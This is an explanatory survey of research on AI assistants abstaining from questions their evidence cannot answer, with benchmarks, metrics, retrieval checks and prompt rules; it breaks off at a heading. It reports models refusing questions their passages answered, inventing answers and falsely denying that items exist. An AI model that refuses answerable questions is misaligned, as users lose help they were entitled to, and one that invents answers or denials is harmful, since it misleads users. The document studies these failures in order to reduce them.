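# How AI assistants decline questions their evidence cannot answer, and how they stream their reasoning

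## What grounded answers and refusals are, and how they are measured

An AI assistant answers questions using a language model, a program trained on a very large amount of text to continue a piece of writing. Some of what the assistant states comes from that training, and some may come from documents it looks up when it receives the question. An answer is grounded if this evidence supports its claims. When the evidence falls short, the assistant should decline by telling the user that the evidence does not support an answer. Researchers mostly call this abstention.

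*DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested language models on a player's question about the video game *Minecraft*: how many armor points does copper horse armor provide? The answer is 4. The models could search the game's wiki only as it stood on 31 March 2025, and its page on copper horse armor dates from 29 July 2025. The search therefore returned pages about horses and about leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armor, each with its own number of points, but nothing about copper.

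Gemma 4 31B, a Google model, replied that the passages did not contain the answer. It added that it would need to know whether copper horse armor existed at all, since the text listed only the other four kinds. Qwen3 32B, from Alibaba, replied that copper horse armor is "not a recognized item in the game" and would therefore give 0 points, then offered the figure for golden horse armor in case the player had meant that. Llama 3.3 70B, from Meta, was working without any documents and replied 8. (With the wiki passages in front of it, the same model declined.)

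Only Gemma's reply counts as declining. Qwen's is a premise denial, an unsupported claim that something named in the question does not exist. Llama's is an invention. A player holding the armor will know that the denial is false. Thakur and colleagues worry more about software agents that take in such answers automatically and may not notice that they are unsupported.

Language models handle text in tokens, pieces that are often shorter than a word. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of DEEPSEEK, which a model may process as D, EEP, SEE and K. Most assistants stream their replies, sending tokens to the screen as the model produces them, so a user can start reading a reply before it is finished. Many models also write a reasoning trace, in which they work through the question before giving a final answer. Qwen's reasoning mode was on when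 it denied that the armor existed.

Parametric knowledge is what a model learned in training and can state without any document. It is named after the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, the system searches a document collection and gives the model the passages it finds along with the question. Gemma and Qwen answered with RAG. Llama answered without it, so its 8 came only from the parametric knowledge it had or lacked.

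### Support, truth and safety

A grounded answer can be false if its source is out of date. The March 2025 wiki supports the answer that leather, iron, gold and diamond are the only kinds of horse armor, but that answer has been wrong since copper horse armor was added.

An answer can also be true without evidence to support it. GPT-OSS 120B, an OpenAI model with a published knowledge cut-off of June 2024, scored 19.8% on the unanswerable questions in *DECLINECRAFT* without any documents, although all of them concern wiki pages from April 2025 or later. Thakur and colleagues attribute this to lucky guesses based on older game rules. They deliberately kept questions that invite such guesses, for instance whether a new copper tool accepts an enchantment that its iron counterpart already accepts. "Yes" may well be right, but neither the documents nor the model's training establishes it. They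 likewise give no credit to a model that denies an item's existence without grounds, even if the item does not exist.

Careful evaluations score correctness and evidence support separately. In *MARO*, Khoeurn, Oh and colleagues (2026) built a question-answering system over 245 Korean regional policy reports, where a passage can be on the right topic but give the figure for the wrong year or region. They graded its answers on both properties. The support score depends on which passages the grader sees. They split 20 of the system's answers, drawn from cases where it had been more complete than a simpler system, into 195 claims. Passages that the benchmark had marked as evidence supported 24% of the claims, other passages that the system had retrieved supported a further 55%, and 10% of the claims contradicted a retrieved source.

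Declining also differs from a safety refusal, in which the assistant refuses because a request is harmful or forbidden, whatever the evidence. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim et al., 2025), a test of abstention across 20 datasets, distinguishes refusals based on policy, safety or copyright from questions that have no definitive answer. In one example, a dog owner whose vet has prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram asks how much to give, but doesn't state the dog's weight. An assistant that declines because the weight is missing can answer once the owner supplies it, while one that refuses to discuss medication will still refuse. The two replies may be worded identically, so the useful check is whether more evidence would change the reply.

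### Why a question may have no answer

Sometimes the evidence exists but the assistant does not have it. *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (2020) sorted 800 unanswerable questions in six languages from two existing collections. Some had answers on the web, in articles the search had failed to retrieve. In other cases the assistant's evidence is too old, as with the copper horse armor. Kirichenko and colleagues call such questions stale.

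A question may also rest on a false premise. Someone once typed "what harry potter movie came out in 2008" into a search engine, but none came out that year. Other questions are underspecified, like the one about the dog's dose or "What is the exact weight of a watermelon?", an example from *Knowledge of Knowledge* (2023). Others are unknowable, at least for now, such as which stock will perform best in 2030 or whether there are aliens. Further details would make an underspecified question answerable, but not an unknowable one.

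Researchers classify unanswerable questions differently. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2023) sorted 100 of them into five groups, which include philosophical and purely subjective questions, and Kirichenko and colleagues warn that their own six categories overlap. The categories still matter because they call for different replies. An assistant should correct a false premise, ask for clarification when a question is underspecified, and tell the user what is missing when evidence is lacking.

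False premises and outdated evidence are the hardest pair to tell apart, and confusing them leads to premise denials. The Harry Potter film of 2008 and the copper horse armor look alike to the model because neither appears in its sources. The difference is whether the sources could be complete on the point. A list of the films and their release dates, drawn up after 2008, is enough to show that no film came out that year, but a list of horse armor from March 2025 cannot show that copper horse armor doesn't exist for someone playing a year later. Correcting a premise therefore requires evidence that the thing does not exist, and absence from the sources is not enough. Thakur and colleagues reviewed their unanswerable questions by hand and removed 21 malformed ones, including some about made-up items such as steel, for which a denial would have been the right reply.

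Whether a question is unanswerable depends on which sources the assistant may use. A question that the documents leave open may be easy to answer from the model's parametric knowledge. It is also difficult to confirm that a question is unanswerable. Khoeurn and colleagues documented a search of their reports for each of their ten unanswerable questions, but they concede that these notes do not rule out a reading of the question that has an answer.

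### Counting answers and refusals

A question may or may not be answerable, and the assistant may or may not answer it, so there are four possible outcomes. In a made-up example, an assistant faces 100 questions and has evidence that settles 80 of them.

| | Assistant answers | Assistant declines | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable | 72 (64 right, 8 wrong) | 8 | 80 |
| Unanswerable | 8 (all wrong) | 12 | 20 |
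| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The correct abstention rate is the share of unanswerable questions on which the assistant admits it lacks the answer. Here it did so on 12 out of 20, or 60%. The 8 answerable questions it declined, 10% of all the answerable ones, are false refusals, assuming it could have answered them correctly from its evidence.

Coverage is the share of all questions that the assistant answers, here 80%. Selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Of the assistant's 80 answers, 16 were wrong, so its selective risk is 20%. In symbols, let g(x) be 1 if the assistant answers question x and 0 if it declines, and let the loss L(x) be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Coverage is then the average of g(x), and selective risk is the average of L(x)·g(x) divided by coverage, which here is 0.16 / 0.80 = 0.20.

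An assistant can usually lower its selective risk by answering only when it is surest, but this also lowers its coverage. Plotting risk against coverage gives a risk-coverage curve, which *SelectiveNet* (2019) treats as the complete performance profile of such a system. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two standard ways to choose a point on the curve. A designer can set a maximum error rate and maximize coverage within it, or set the coverage and minimize the error rate.

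Coverage and selective risk shift with the mix of questions because they are calculated from both rows of the table, while the correct abstention rate and the false refusal rate each use only one. Suppose the same assistant receives 50 answerable and 50 unanswerable questions and behaves as before. It answers 45 of the answerable ones, 40 of them correctly, and 20 of the unanswerable ones. Coverage falls to 65% and selective risk rises to 25 out of 65, about 38%, while the correct abstention rate is still 60%. A low selective risk on a test with few unanswerable questions is therefore weak evidence of low risk in a service whose users ask many.

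Some replies are neither a full answer nor a plain refusal. Khoeurn and colleagues put 100 questions, 10 of them unanswerable, to a plain RAG system and to their own system, in which five language-model agents plan, search, select, write and check. In the first run, the plain system declined all 10 unanswerable questions, a correct abstention rate of 100%, though with only ten questions the 95% interval extends down to 72%. It also declined 18 of the 90 answerable questions, a false refusal rate of 20%. The five-agent system never plainly declined. On nine of the ten unanswerable questions it hedged, meaning that it acknowledged the gap and then supplied related information anyway.

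That system's correct abstention rate is 90% if a hedge counts as declining and zero if it counts as an answer. Kirichenko and colleagues define abstention broadly enough that a reply with caveats or a partial answer can qualify. Khoeurn and colleagues report hedges as a third outcome, which is safer because counting them as either refusals or answers obscures what the user read.

Premise denials raise the same problem on a larger scale. Without retrieval, the models in *DECLINECRAFT* acknowledged missing knowledge on an average of 17.1% of the unanswerable questions and denied the premise of 32.4%. Counting every denial as a refusal would give a refusal rate of about half. Thakur and colleagues exclude denials from the correct abstention rate. The copper horse armor example supports this choice, since Qwen gave two numbers with its denial and did not admit that anything was missing.

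False refusals also need checking, because a benchmark usually labels a question answerable if the answer is anywhere in the collection. Khoeurn and colleagues found that in 8 of the plain system's 18 false refusals, the eight passages given to the model included at least one marked as evidence. In the other 10, judging by the markings, the search had missed the evidence. Declining was then a fair response to the passages the model had, although the user still didn't get an answer that the collection contained.

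In other cases, a model refuses even though its evidence clearly contains the answer. A *Minecraft* player asked which mob, the game's word for a creature, would make an attacking cave spider run away. The top passage given to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, stated that cave spiders are scared of armadillos, but the model replied that the context did not contain the answer.

### When declining is the better bet

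Counting outcomes does not settle how often an assistant should decline. That depends on what a mistake costs. Let a right answer be worth 1 and declining 0, and let a wrong answer cost c. If the assistant's answer has probability p of being right, answering is worth on average

p − c(1 − p).

Answering beats declining when this is greater than zero, that is, when p > c(1 − p). Collecting the terms in p gives p(1 + c) > c, and so

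p > c / (1 + c).

With c = 3, the assistant should answer only if its chance of being right exceeds 0.75. The threshold is 0.5 with c = 1 and 0.9 with c = 9. With c = 0 the threshold is zero, so the assistant should always guess, like a student in an exam that gives zero marks for both a blank and a mistake.

Kalai and colleagues propose to write the threshold into the instructions of a test: answer only if you are more than t confident, because a mistake costs t/(1 − t) points. This is the same rule solved for the penalty. (For t = 0.75 they print a penalty of 2, but their formula gives 3.)

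With a penalty of c = 3 for each wrong answer, the invented assistant's 64 right and 16 wrong answers earn 64 − 48 = 16 points. If it had answered everything, getting the 8 false refusals right and the 12 unanswerable questions wrong, it would have had 72 right and 28 wrong, for 72 − 84 = −12 points. At c = 0.5, answering everything scores higher, with 58 points against 56. The two scores are equal at c = 2/3. The assistant would have got 8 of the 20 questions it declined right, a chance of 0.4, and c/(1 + c) equals 0.4 when c is 2/3.

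An older form of the rule, which C. K. Chow published in 1970, assigns a loss of 1 to an error, 0 to a right answer and a fixed d to declining. The system should then answer when p, its chance of being right, is above 1 − d. The two forms agree if d = 1/(1 + c), so a penalty of c = 3 corresponds to d = 0.25. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) notes that Chow's version only requires knowing whether p is above the threshold. With d = 0.2, the threshold is 0.8, and the decision is the same at p = 0.88 and p = 0.96. An assistant can therefore follow the rule without estimating p exactly.

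The rule penalizes every mistake equally, although a wrong dose of prednisone is more serious than a wrong number of armor points, so anyone who deploys an assistant has to choose c for the use at hand. The rule also considers only how likely an answer is to be right, not whether it is grounded. A model might be 90% sure that a copper tool accepts the same enchantment as an iron one. Under the rule with c = 3, it should answer, but *DECLINECRAFT* would mark that answer as a failure to abstain. Which result is better depends on whether the user wants an answer that is probably right or one that can be traced to a source. An assistant that answers and labels its guesses as guesses would serve many users well, but a score that only separates answering from abstaining has no category for labeled guesses.

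### Where the ideas came from

Letting a machine decline began in classification, the task of assigning labels to things. In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues trace the practice to work by Chow and by Martin Hellman in 1970. They separate ambiguous cases, for instance those missing a needed feature, from novel cases, which are unlike anything in the training data. The dog's dose resembles the ambiguous kind and copper horse armor the novel kind. Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener described the risk-coverage curve in 2010. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Geifman and El-Yaniv brought the method to modern neural networks. The user sets an error rate, and the classifier rejects as many cases as it must to stay within it. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they could guarantee 2% error with 99.9% probability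 while still classifying almost 60% of the images, counting an answer as correct if the right label was among the model's top five. Question answering adopted the idea with SQuAD 2.0, a 2018 reading test in which some passages lack the answer and the system should abstain. By 2022, some systems combined declining with evidence. GopherCite, introduced in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022), backed its answers with quotations that software could check word for word against the source. Human raters judged whether each quotation supported the claim, a second model learned to predict their ratings, and the system could decline when the predicted rating was low.

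## Checking whether the retrieved evidence is enough

An assistant that relies on retrieval can decline for the right reason only if something checks whether the retrieved passages can answer the question, and the search does not do this. In *DECLINECRAFT*, which uses a common pipeline design, Thakur and colleagues split the *Minecraft* wiki into 11,612 passages of at most 1,500 characters, each headed by its page title. Two searches then rank the passages for each question. BM25, a keyword search, scores passages by the words they share with the question, giving rare words more weight. The other search compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes from texts so that similar meanings get similar numbers.

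The system takes the top 20 passages from each search and merges the two rankings. It gives a passage at rank r in a list 1/(60 + r) points, then adds the passage's points from both lists. A passage ranked tenth in both lists gets 2/70 points (about 0.029), more than the 1/61 (about 0.016) for a passage ranked first in one list and missing from the other. The system then gives the model the question and the five passages with the most points.

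This procedure always returns five passages, whatever the question. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (Chen, Hua and Xiao, 2026) contrasts it with a web cache, which reports a miss when it lacks the requested page. The search returned five passages for the question about copper horse armor even though the wiki did not cover copper. The search can also miss an answer that the wiki contains. For 9% of the answerable questions, the passage supporting the answer was not among the five.

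### Relevant passages that settle nothing

A relevance score measures how closely a passage matches the topic of a question. Chen and colleagues show the limits of this with the question "When was Parasite's director born?" One passage names the film's director, Bong Joon-ho, a second gives his birth year as 1969, and a third reports that the film won an award in 2019. The first two passages together answer the question. The first and third are both about the film, but neither gives the director's birth year, and a careless reader might mistake 2019 for it.

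Neither the passage that names the director nor the one that gives his birth year is enough alone, so scoring each passage separately cannot show whether the set is sufficient. Sufficiency also depends on the exact question. If the user asks where the director was born, the same two passages are just as close to the topic but no longer enough.

Chen and colleagues tested how well word overlap, the share of a question's words that appear in the passage, identifies answerable questions in SQuAD 2.0. It separated them from unrelated questions almost perfectly, with a score of 0.993 where chance is 0.5. The score fell to 0.573 when the comparison was with unanswerable questions that annotators had written about the same passage.

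The model that writes the answer also often fails to notice that evidence is missing. Chen and colleagues told 12 open models, with 135 million to 32 billion parameters, to reply "unanswerable" when the documents lacked the answer. They gave each model 300 questions with sufficient passages and 300 with insufficient ones. The models answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of the insufficient cases, and some also refused many of the sufficient ones, up to 29.7%. These models are small by the standards of late 2026, so the results may not apply to the largest ones.

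### A definition of sufficient context

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines when retrieved context is enough to answer a question. The context is sufficient if and only if some answer to the question is plausible given the information in it. "Plausible" means that the answer is of the right kind, such as a place if the question asks for a birthplace. The context must contain everything needed for a definitive answer, so incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory passages are insufficient.

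A running system can use the definition because applying it does not require knowing the right answer. For the same reason, context can be sufficient even when the answer it supports is wrong, as when the outdated wiki is used to answer a question about the kinds of horse armor.

A reader may combine facts from several passages but may not assume a missing connection between them. "Bob's mother was born in New York" does not establish where Bob was born, unless the context adds that Bob's mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York. Similarly, "Ali lives in Paris" does not establish which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. A further sentence about Ali taking the train from Paris to Marseille would establish that the country is France.

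Joren and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, to label contexts in bulk. They prompted it to list the smaller questions that lead to the answer, including any about assumptions hidden in the original question and any arithmetic. The model answers these one by one, explains its conclusion and outputs 1 if the context is sufficient or 0 if it is not. The prompt includes one worked example, about the year in which the publisher of *Roald Dahl's Guide to Railway Safety* ceased to exist. According to the passage provided, the publisher was the British Railways Board, which operated from 1963 to 2001, so the label is 1.

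Gemini agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 difficult cases. With so few cases, the 95% interval runs from about 87% to 96%. Without the worked example, Gemini's accuracy was 87.0%. FLAMe, a cheaper model with 24 billion parameters, reached 87.8%. Simply checking whether the context contains the correct answer reached 80.9%, but this requires knowing the answer in advance.

### What models do when the context falls short

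On the same 115 cases, Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, answered 84.1% of questions correctly and 14.3% wrongly when the context was sufficient, and hardly ever declined. When the context was insufficient, it declined half the questions and answered 40.4% wrongly, while OpenAI's GPT-4o, also from 2024, declined 61.5% and answered 15.4% wrongly. On larger benchmarks, which Gemini labelled instead of people, wrong answers tended to outnumber refusals when context was insufficient, especially on questions that need facts from several passages.

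The models declined less often with retrieval. On a set of questions that all have answers, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% without documents and 52% with them. Some of that drop is intended, since many of the retrieved passages contained the answer. Joren and colleagues suspect that having any context also makes a model more confident.

The large models answered 35–62% of questions correctly even when the context was insufficient. In many cases, they had learned the answer in training. Some questions had only two possible answers, such as which of two bands has more members. In others, the models combined part of the answer from the passages with what they had learned in training. For example, one question asked which role an actress from the film *Claudine's Return* had played in a television series. The passages listed the film's actresses but not their television roles.

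### Combining the label with the model's confidence

An assistant that declined whenever the label was "insufficient" would throw away all these correct answers. Joren and colleagues therefore combined the label with the model's own estimate of how likely it was to be right. For open models, they sampled 20 answers to each question and asked the model five times whether the answer was correct. This would have cost too much for commercial models, so they asked those models for their two most likely answers and a probability for each.

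A logistic regression, a simple statistical model that predicts a yes-or-no outcome, then weighs the two signals. Let s be 1 if the context is sufficient and 0 if not, and let q be the model's confidence. The regression computes a score a + b·s + w·q, with a, b and w fitted to past questions, and the assistant answers if the score reaches a threshold T. For positive w, this means it answers when

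q ≥ (T − a − b·s) / w.

A "sufficient" label therefore lowers the confidence the assistant needs by b/w. Suppose b is 1, w is 4 and the assistant needs a confidence of 0.85 when the context is insufficient. With sufficient context, it needs only 0.60. A designer can move along the risk-coverage curve by changing T, without retraining the model.

Using the label along with confidence raised the percentage of given answers that were correct by 2–10% compared with using confidence alone. The largest gain, over 10%, came from Gemma 2 27B on HotpotQA, a benchmark of questions about Wikipedia, when the model answered only the questions it was most confident about. Gemini 1.5 Pro gained over 5% on the same benchmark when it answered about 70% of the questions. Gemma was right only 18.4% of the time on Musique, a harder benchmark whose questions chain two to four facts. The label's weight in the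 regression was zero on that benchmark, and adding it did not improve the results.

The labels for this experiment came from FLAMe, which processes the context in pieces of 1,600 tokens. The whole context is labeled sufficient if any one piece is. If the director's name and birth year fall into different pieces, the context can be labeled insufficient even though the two pieces together are enough. This may help explain the lack of gain on Musique.

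The method lets a confident model answer from memory when the passages are insufficient. When users need grounded answers, it is better to use the label alone to decide whether to answer, though this loses some correct answers.

### Detecting the gap before writing an answer

Asking the model for its confidence means running it at least once on every question, including those it will decline. Chen and colleagues wanted a check that runs first and costs less than the answer. Their scorer, RINSE, looks only at the question and the passages and combines three readings of them:

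- The first splits the question into short overlapping pieces and finds the best match for each piece among the passages. It catches cases where the passages leave out part of the question.
- The second is a small model trained to extract answers. It compares its best candidate answer in each passage with the option "no answer", and so catches passages that stay on topic without answering.
- For the third, a model with 1.5 billion parameters reads the five most relevant passages together. RINSE takes the numbers inside the model at one layer and measures how far they point in the direction that separated sufficient from insufficient sets in training.

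Longer lists of passages tend to score higher on all three measures, so RINSE adjusts each score for the number of passages, puts the three scores on a common scale and adds them up.

Chen and colleagues tested RINSE on pairs of cases from six datasets. Each pair has one sufficient and one insufficient case built from the same material. The score is the share of pairs in which a method ranks the sufficient case higher, with ties counting half. RINSE averaged 0.837, compared with 0.746 for the best earlier method that runs locally. The prompt from *Sufficient Context* scored 0.784 on GPT-6 Luna, a recent OpenAI model, but only 0.540 on a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

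RINSE's lead over GPT-6 Luna is partly due to how the comparison is scored. Luna gave yes-or-no labels, which tied on 26–57% of the pairs, while RINSE gives a continuous score that rarely ties. A labeler that tied on 40% of the pairs and ranked the rest correctly would score 0.80. Luna still scored higher on SQuAD 2.0 (0.799 against 0.684), where the unanswerable questions reuse words from the passage. The two were nearly level on passages from two real search systems (0.813 for RINSE and 0.800 for Luna).

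Chen and colleagues also checked whether shortcuts could solve their test. On one dataset, counting the passages was enough to score 0.891. RINSE scored 0.926 there, but only 0.773 on pairs with equal numbers of passages, where Luna scored 0.774. On their HotpotQA pairs, a word-overlap measure alone scored 0.941, better than RINSE's 0.853. On the pairs that tied on word overlap, RINSE scored 0.776 and Luna 0.709. RINSE therefore detects something beyond these shortcuts, but its reported average probably overstates how much.

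Its clearer advantage is speed. It took a median of 36.5 milliseconds per question on one graphics processor, less than any of the 12 models needed for a short answer. When it screened questions for those models, they answered 51.1% of the cases with insufficient evidence, down from 63.6%. They also answered fewer of the cases with sufficient evidence, 78.3% instead of 86.1%.

Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does and on how many of the questions have sufficient passages. If half of them do, the gate prevents 12.5 wrong answers for every 7.8 right ones it blocks. This assumes that every answer from sufficient passages is right and every other answer is wrong. The gate is then worthwhile if the harm of a wrong answer is more than 7.8/12.5, or about 0.6, times the value of a right one. If nine questions in ten have sufficient passages, the harm has to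 be more than about 5.6 times that value.

### Questions that a cut-off date makes unanswerable

Joren and colleagues used questions that all have answers somewhere. A model that answers without sufficient passages may already know the answer, which makes it hard to say when it should have declined. Thakur and colleagues designed the unanswerable questions in *DECLINECRAFT* so that neither the model's own knowledge nor the retrieved passages contain the answer. These 300 questions concern facts from 170 pages that first appeared between April 2025 and September 2026, after the searchable wiki's cut-off date. The 700 answerable questions concern facts in the older wiki.

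Limiting the search by date keeps a fact out of the results, but a model may still have learned it in training, so Thakur and colleagues also asked every model the unanswerable questions without documents. None did better than GPT-OSS 120B, whose correct answers were lucky guesses, so they found no sign that the other models had learned the new pages.

A language model wrote all the questions in the same way. It invented a short scenario from three random passages of the old wiki, took a fact from a related passage and asked a question that requires that fact. A second model checked each question against the old wiki. The phrasing of a question reveals little about which of the two kinds it is. A classifier that saw the wording without the names of game items scored 0.57 at telling them apart, where 0.5 is chance.

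The scenarios make declining harder because they lead the search toward the passages they were written from. For 71.3% of the unanswerable questions, the five retrieved passages included one of these. When Thakur and colleagues removed the scenarios, the mean correct abstention rate of ten models rose from 50.9% to 57.4%.

They tested 27 models, 13 of them with reasoning switched both on and off, for a total of 40 configurations. With one search, the mean correct abstention rate rose from 17.1% to 56.4%, and the rise was statistically significant in 38 of the 40 configurations. Accuracy on the answerable questions also rose, from 24.3% to 68.5%. Premise denials fell from 32.4% to 13.8% of replies to unanswerable questions.

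The two conditions differed in their refusal instructions as well as their passages. Without documents, the prompt told a model to refuse if its own knowledge lacked the answer. With documents, it told the model to refuse if "the provided context or your own knowledge" lacked it, which literally means refusing whenever either source falls short. This wording may explain some of the rise, but the experiment cannot show how much.

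### When the model can search again

Thakur and colleagues then let each model search again. The model starts with the same five passages and judges whether they are sufficient. If they aren't, it describes what is missing and writes one to five follow-up questions for the wiki. The system then retrieves up to five new passages for these questions. After at most two extra rounds, the model answers from everything it has collected.

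The mean correct abstention rate fell from 56.4% to 46.4%. The rate fell significantly in 30 configurations and rose significantly in none. Accuracy barely changed, from 68.5% to 69.3%. Premise denials rose from 13.8% to 17.5%, which accounts for just over a third of the lost abstentions, and the rest became attempted answers.

In one case, a player asked GPT-OSS 120B for the distinct archetypes of the Sulfur Cube, a creature added to the game after the cut-off. The creature has twelve, each depending on the block it absorbs. Without documents, the model invented three, called Normal, Charged and Explosive. With one search, it received passages that did not mention the creature and correctly declined to answer. When the model could search again, it found the page on the Magma Cube, an older creature, and replied that the Magma Cube is "sometimes called a 'Sulfur Cube'" and comes in large,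 medium and small.

The first search exposed a gap, and the later ones found material close enough that the model used it to fill the gap. The second page was relevant by any ordinary score, but it did not state that the two creatures are the same. The model supplied that link itself, which is not allowed under the definition of sufficient context.

Retrieving more passages in a single search has a similar but smaller effect. In a test of eight models, the mean correct abstention rate was 58.5% and accuracy was 54.7% with one passage. With five passages, correct abstention fell to 52.4% and accuracy rose to 70.4%. With ten, the figures were 49.9% and 72.2%, so the last five passages raised accuracy by less than 2 points while lowering correct abstention by another 2.5.

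Better search did not help models decline questions their evidence could not answer either. Thakur and colleagues gave 12 models five passages from each of six versions of the search. Some versions used query rewriting, in which a language model turns the question into three shorter searches. Some used reranking, in which a second model reads each passage together with the question and reorders the results.

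| Search method | Correct abstention rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords only | 59.4% | 65.7% |
| Embeddings only | 52.2% | 70.6% |
| Both merged (the default) | 54.7% | 70.1% |
| Merged, with reranking | 52.5% | 71.5% |
| Merged, with query rewriting | 52.5% | 69.4% |
| Merged, with both additions | 49.8% | 71.4% |

With both additions, the rate fell for all 12 models. Only 3 of the 60 comparisons with the default were significant, so most of the individual drops could be due to chance. The 12 models also received the same passages, so they are not 12 independent trials. The keyword search had the highest abstention rate and the lowest accuracy. This may be because methods that match by meaning are better at finding both the right passage and a misleadingly similar one, but Thakur and colleagues did not test this explanation.

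### Searching for answers that do not exist

Some questions have no answer in any collection, so searching for one is wasted effort. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, built a test of 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. The unanswerable questions ask about the unknown, such as the winner of a future World Cup, rest on a false premise ("How many eggs do tigers lay?") or leave out something essential ("What is the capital of Georgia?"). For each one, they looked for an answerable question of similar meaning and length, so that topic and length would not reveal which questions were unanswerable.

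Xie and colleagues tested nine models with and without a search tool that returned three Wikipedia passages at a time and allowed up to ten searches. With search, mean accuracy on answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, while mean abstention on unanswerable ones fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. Their headline figures of 24.0% and 12.8% are relative changes, equivalent to 13.3 and 7.0 percentage points.

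Most of the fall in abstention comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which dropped from 60.8% without search to 27.5% with it. The other eight fell only slightly on average, from 52.7% to 50.2%. (The figures printed for each model give a nine-model average of 53.6% without search, slightly less than the 54.7% reported.)

In one case, search led Kimi-K2, a Chinese open model, to answer a question it had otherwise declined. When asked for the coordinates of Atlantis without search, it replied that nobody has ever shown the city to exist. After one search, it gave the coordinates of the Richat Structure, a rock formation in Mauritania, as the most promising location.

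Xie and colleagues also varied how many times o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, could search. As the limit rose from 0 to 19, its abstention rate fell from 52.3% to 46.3%. Accuracy on answerable questions leveled off after about seven searches. To track resource use, they added up the tokens the model wrote, a quarter of the tokens it read and 500 for every search, then divided the total by the number of correct responses. The result grew from 722 to 9,120.

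Six models abstained on 89–99% of unanswerable questions when every retrieved passage suggested that the question had no answer, but on only 16–20% when no passage did. Such passages made up only 13–22% of those retrieved for unanswerable questions, since reference works mostly record what people know. However, the comparison groups questions by what the search found, so the passages may not explain the whole difference. Questions with well-documented flaws may be easier to recognize anyway.

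The four remedies they tried partly check this. Three change the instructions, and the fourth adds to the collection ten artificial documents per question, each explaining why the information is unavailable. The figures are averages over six models, all with search.

| Remedy | Accuracy on answerable questions | Abstention on unanswerable questions | Cost per correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 50.2% | 733 |
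| Telling the model that a question may be unanswerable | 69.9% | 60.2% | 555 |
| The same, with worked examples | 69.6% | 63.4% | 584 |
| Asking the model first whether the question is answerable | 69.9% | 61.5% | 664 |
| Adding documents about missing information | 70.9% | 53.8% | 736 |

The instructions raised abstention by 10 to 13 points and lowered accuracy by less than 2 points. The worked examples include questions about a future president, the capital of the moon and the weather in an unspecified place. These match the three kinds of unanswerable question in the test, so the gain might be smaller on other kinds. The added documents helped little. Xie and colleagues suggest that the documents ranked too low for the search to return them, or that ordinary passages outnumbered them. The result therefore does not show how well such a document works once the model has read it.

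### Why search helped in one test and hurt in the other

One search more than tripled the correct abstention rate in *DECLINECRAFT*, while access to search lowered abstention in the test by Xie and colleagues. Different scoring does not explain the opposite results. Xie and colleagues count correcting a false premise as abstention. If premise denials also count as abstention in *DECLINECRAFT*, the rate still rises from 49.5% to 70.2% with one search, then drops back to 63.9% with repeated searching.

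The kind of question is a more likely reason. A question about copper horse armor looks ordinary, and only the passages, which list other materials, hint that something is missing. A model can recognize that the question about tiger eggs is flawed without any documents, so passages about tigers can only confirm the flaw or distract from it.

The instructions also differed. Thakur and colleagues told every model when to refuse and what words to use, while Xie and colleagues added such an instruction only as a remedy. Xie and colleagues did not report how the models behave with the instruction but without search, so their results cannot show whether search still lowers abstention when models are told they may decline.

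In both studies, searching repeatedly made models decline less often and added little accuracy, but neither study isolates the reason. In *DECLINECRAFT*, the loop changes the number of passages, the wording of the searches and the model's task at the same time. For 11 models, Thakur and colleagues also ran a single search with ten passages. The mean correct abstention rate was 56.8% with five passages, 51.7% with ten and 44.9% with the loop. Extra text alone can therefore lower the rate by about 5 points, compared with a total drop of about 12 with the loop. The other 7 points could come from the follow-up questions, from the step in which the model judges its own evidence, or from more text, because the loop can collect up to 15 passages.

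The loop has another weakness that neither study tested. The model's verdict on its passages decides only whether to search again. The loop does not check the passages after the second extra round, and the prompt for the final answer does not include the earlier verdicts. A model may therefore judge its evidence insufficient twice and still answer without taking those verdicts into account. Comparing this loop with one that ran a final check, and declined if the passages failed it, would show how much of the loss comes from discarding the verdicts.

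## Instructing a model to answer only from its sources

The simplest way to make a model decline is for a developer to add a rule telling it to do so in the prompt, the text it receives along with the question and the passages. This requires no training and no separate labeler to check whether the context is sufficient.

Such an instruction usually tells the model to use only the given passages, cite the source of each claim, and decline if the passages do not suffice. Khoeurn and colleagues ran a plain RAG system over Korean policy reports with a prompt that told the model to answer only from the retrieved content, cite the report's title and page, and otherwise reply with a fixed sentence, "this cannot be confirmed in the retrieved material". The system declined every unanswerable question but also a fifth of the answerable ones, and two further runs gave nearly the same result.

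Khoeurn and colleagues describe no such sentence for their five-agent system, which hedged instead of declining. Its prompt forbade content absent from the sources and required numbered citations. They also built versions that gave a fixed refusal when the answer's claims failed a check. These versions declined 5 to 8 of the 10 unanswerable questions and 6 to 11 of the 90 answerable ones.

*RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) used a more detailed instruction. The model may make everyday inferences and do simple arithmetic, but only with facts from the passages. If the passages do not support a complete and faithful answer, it must output only a refusal code. Three codes are for questions that are ambiguous, rest on a false premise or ask for an opinion. Three are for passages that contradict each other, lack the information or give it at the wrong level of detail, such as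 two salaries when the user wants the average for fifty employees. A seventh code covers everything else.

This wording encourages a model to deny premises. It applies the false-premise code to anything the passages contradict or simply don't support, and ranks that code above the one for missing information. A model that followed it literally would report copper horse armor as a false premise because the old wiki does not mention it.

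### A field for the decision

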